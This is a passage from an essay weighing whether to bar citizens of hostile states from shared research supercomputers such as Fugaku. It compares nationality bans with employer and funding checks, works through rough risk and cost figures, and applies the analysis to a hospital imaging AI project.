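Some people would go further than these programmes and keep citizens of hostile states, or people who work for institutions there, off important research machines altogether. Their argument has four premises:

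1. Some states task researchers with collecting information.
2. An account on a shared machine is a foothold for an attack.
3. Checks of nationality or employer can identify the risky applicants.
4. Excluding these applicants costs science less than the attacks would.

**States do give researchers intelligence tasks.** A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Ji Chaoqun, who came to Chicago as a student, gathered background information for Chinese intelligence on engineers and scientists it might recruit. An American court sentenced him to eight years in prison in 2023. He did not copy research from a cluster, however.

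How often it happens is much less certain. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ended in 2022. MIT Technology Review examined the cases in 2021 and found that only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Many of the researchers were charged with hiding ties to China, not with stealing anything. Even the case of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because the judge threw out his espionage convictions.

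Convictions undercount spying because intelligence services try not to get caught. Defenders of the limits can make this point in reply, but it applies to every country and every kind of person, so it isn't evidence that the danger is concentrated among the applicants a ban would exclude.

**An account gives an attacker a foothold.** This premise is easy to defend, because kernel flaws like Copy Fail can turn any account on an unpatched cluster into root access. An operator can make a foothold less useful by giving sensitive projects their own nodes and protected storage, so that an account in the open part of the machine leads to little worth stealing. But these barriers fail, sometimes for days before a patch arrives, and who has an account matters during that time.

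**The weakest premise is that checks can identify risky applicants.** RIKEN screened every Fugaku user, but this could not stop an intruder who came in through a public web page. Screening also doesn't stop a thief who uses a stolen account, because the account's owner has already passed it.

A hostile state whose citizens are rejected by a computing centre can also recruit people who would pass a nationality check. Ana Montes, an American citizen, spied for Cuba for 16 years while she worked as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which vetted her much more thoroughly than universities vet students.

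The best reply is that a ban can be useful without catching everyone, because it forces the adversary to steal an account or recruit someone from another country, and both take effort and can go wrong. This is a fair argument when the adversary is a state with limited resources. It is less convincing for a top intelligence service, which does both anyway.

A better check would look at an applicant's ties to foreign governments. Since 2022, Japan's export rules have also covered people living in Japan, including Japanese citizens, who are under a foreign government's strong influence. Such a person might have an employment contract with that government or receive a large part of their income from it. A citizen of a hostile state who fled its police would pass this test. A Japanese professor with a secret second salary from a foreign government would fail it, but only if the professor declared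 the salary or someone else discovered it.

**Exclusion harms science less than attacks do.** The harm from exclusion is still large in AI. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Most of them could be Chinese citizens or have family in China, and excluding them from a shared machine would remove many of its best users.

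Rules that exclude some researchers may also lead others to leave. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 American-based researchers of Chinese descent in the last months of the China Initiative, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Researchers with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. Still, a country that drives researchers away may lose more knowledge to its rival than it would have lost to spies.

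Excluding people by nationality is also unfair to nearly everyone it affects, because a researcher can't change where she was born the way she can give up a second job or a foreign grant.

Defenders of the limits answer that some losses have no upper bound. A stolen weapon design could do far more harm than the loss of a few hundred research careers. This argument holds for a small number of projects but not for most. The imaging team's weights are cheap enough to train that a state could produce its own, and many projects publish everything within a year.

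### What a nationality ban would achieve on one cluster

For a rough calculation, suppose 400 of a cluster's 4,000 users are citizens of countries on an adversary list. Suppose also that a foreign intelligence service has tasked one in 1,000 of these 400 users and one in 10,000 of the other 3,600. Both rates are guesses, and the tenfold difference is meant to favor the case for a ban.

On average, the cluster then has 0.4 tasked users from the listed countries and 0.36 from elsewhere. At the rate of account theft assumed earlier in the discussion of kernel flaws, thieves also control an average of 0.33 accounts at any moment. The total is 1.09 hostile accounts on average, with a 66% chance of at least one.

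If the operator bans the 400 and admits 400 people from other countries instead, the average number of hostile accounts falls to 0.73 and the chance of at least one falls to 52%. Nearly all of the banned users would have been honest. The operator still has to build the same barriers between users, because a hostile account remains more likely than not.

Suppose the operator instead checks every user's employers, funding and second jobs. If this flags half of the tasked users and 2% of the honest ones, staff have to interview about 80 honest people. If the interviews sort everyone flagged correctly, the cluster is left with 0.38 tasked users, slightly fewer than the 0.4 under the ban, and no honest researcher loses access. Interviews will sometimes get it wrong, and a trained agent will have a good cover story. But the comparison suggests that an operator with some staff time can get about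 the same protection without a ban.

Such checks also create a risk, because the operator has to store what it learns. An intelligence service looking for people to recruit or threaten would find a file on researchers' foreign income and family ties even more useful than the identity records exposed at Fugaku. The operator should keep such files away from the cluster's login system and delete them once it has recorded the decision.

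### Money and openness

Checking applicants costs little compared with running a supercomputer. If checking each of 4,000 users takes half an hour a year, the total is 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Protecting the machine itself costs more, and budgets for it are tight.

RIKEN spends only a small part of Fugaku's 14-billion-yen yearly running costs on security. One percent of those costs, 140 million yen, would pay for 14 security staff at 10 million yen each. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five staff, so the centre could have two people on watch at all times and four more to fix the problems they find.

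By 5 December, Fugaku had been shut for three weeks after the break-in. Its running costs for three weeks come to about 800 million yen, nearly six years of that one percent, though an idle machine uses less electricity. Having 14 more staff might not have prevented the intrusion. But if they made such a closure one-fifth less likely at a centre that would otherwise have one every year, they would save about 160 million yen a year, slightly more than they cost. A centre that expects one closure every ten years would have to justify the extra staff by the value of the research and the stolen keys.

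The American plan has a similar priority. The NAIRR Task Force estimated a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. That includes about $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources, $55 million to $65 million a year for the organisation running the NAIRR, and $5 million a year for outside evaluation. These items already add up to the total, so money for security has to come out of them, which can leave less for GPUs.

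Tight budgets also make the machines more open. With little growth in government support, RIKEN and Japan's national universities have looked to partnerships with companies for money, according to 凤凰网's summary of Nikkei Asia's reporting. Companies bring technical secrets, which make the machines more attractive to spies just as more outsiders get access. RIKEN has also made it easier to exchange data with Fugaku over the network. A senior official at the science ministry told Nikkei Asia that Japan had strengthened its defences over the past two or three years, but that threats had grown so quickly in recent months that adding to existing measures was no longer enough.

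These machines are still partly meant to be open to researchers from other countries. In June 2025, RIKEN and EuroHPC signed a letter of intent to let more institutions in HANAMI, a European-Japanese research project, use Fugaku (RIKEN R-CCS, 2025). Scientists who share a machine can run the same program on the same data and find each other's mistakes. If every centre admitted only its own country's citizens, each country would have to buy its own large machine, and most could not afford one.

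### Where the imaging project belongs

Suppose first that the imaging team trains its model only on scans that anyone can download. The project belongs in an open zone, because a closed zone would slow the team down to protect data that is already public. A thief could gain only the code, some unpublished results and the weights. The team can protect these by reserving whole nodes, encrypting checkpoints and keeping a list of hashes elsewhere. The operator should verify each member's identity and employer, as it does for everyone, but has no good reason to ask about nationality unless export law requires it.

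Because the project uses hospital images, it belongs in a secure zone. The patients agreed to medical care, or at most to research by certain people, and nobody can restore their privacy after a leak. The team sends out little data, so it can accept output reviews and a low cap on the amount sent. Only eight people need access, so it is practical to check each person's identity, employer and outside funding, and to close each account on the day its owner leaves.

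A secure zone is likely to have fewer GPUs. If the team could use only 16 there instead of 64, the 30-day run would take about four months. The team can limit the delay by developing its code in the open zone with public or made-up scans and moving only the final training into the secure zone. Code can move into the secure zone once a second person has reviewed it. The trained weights can't move to the open zone until a reviewer has cleared them.

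If one of the eight team members is a citizen of a listed country, the hospital should first check which laws and data agreements apply. If these leave the decision to the hospital, it should ask her the same questions about employers and funding as it asks the other seven. The team has already removed the scans of ministers and generals, so a foreign intelligence service would gain little from recruiting her. The output review also applies to all eight.
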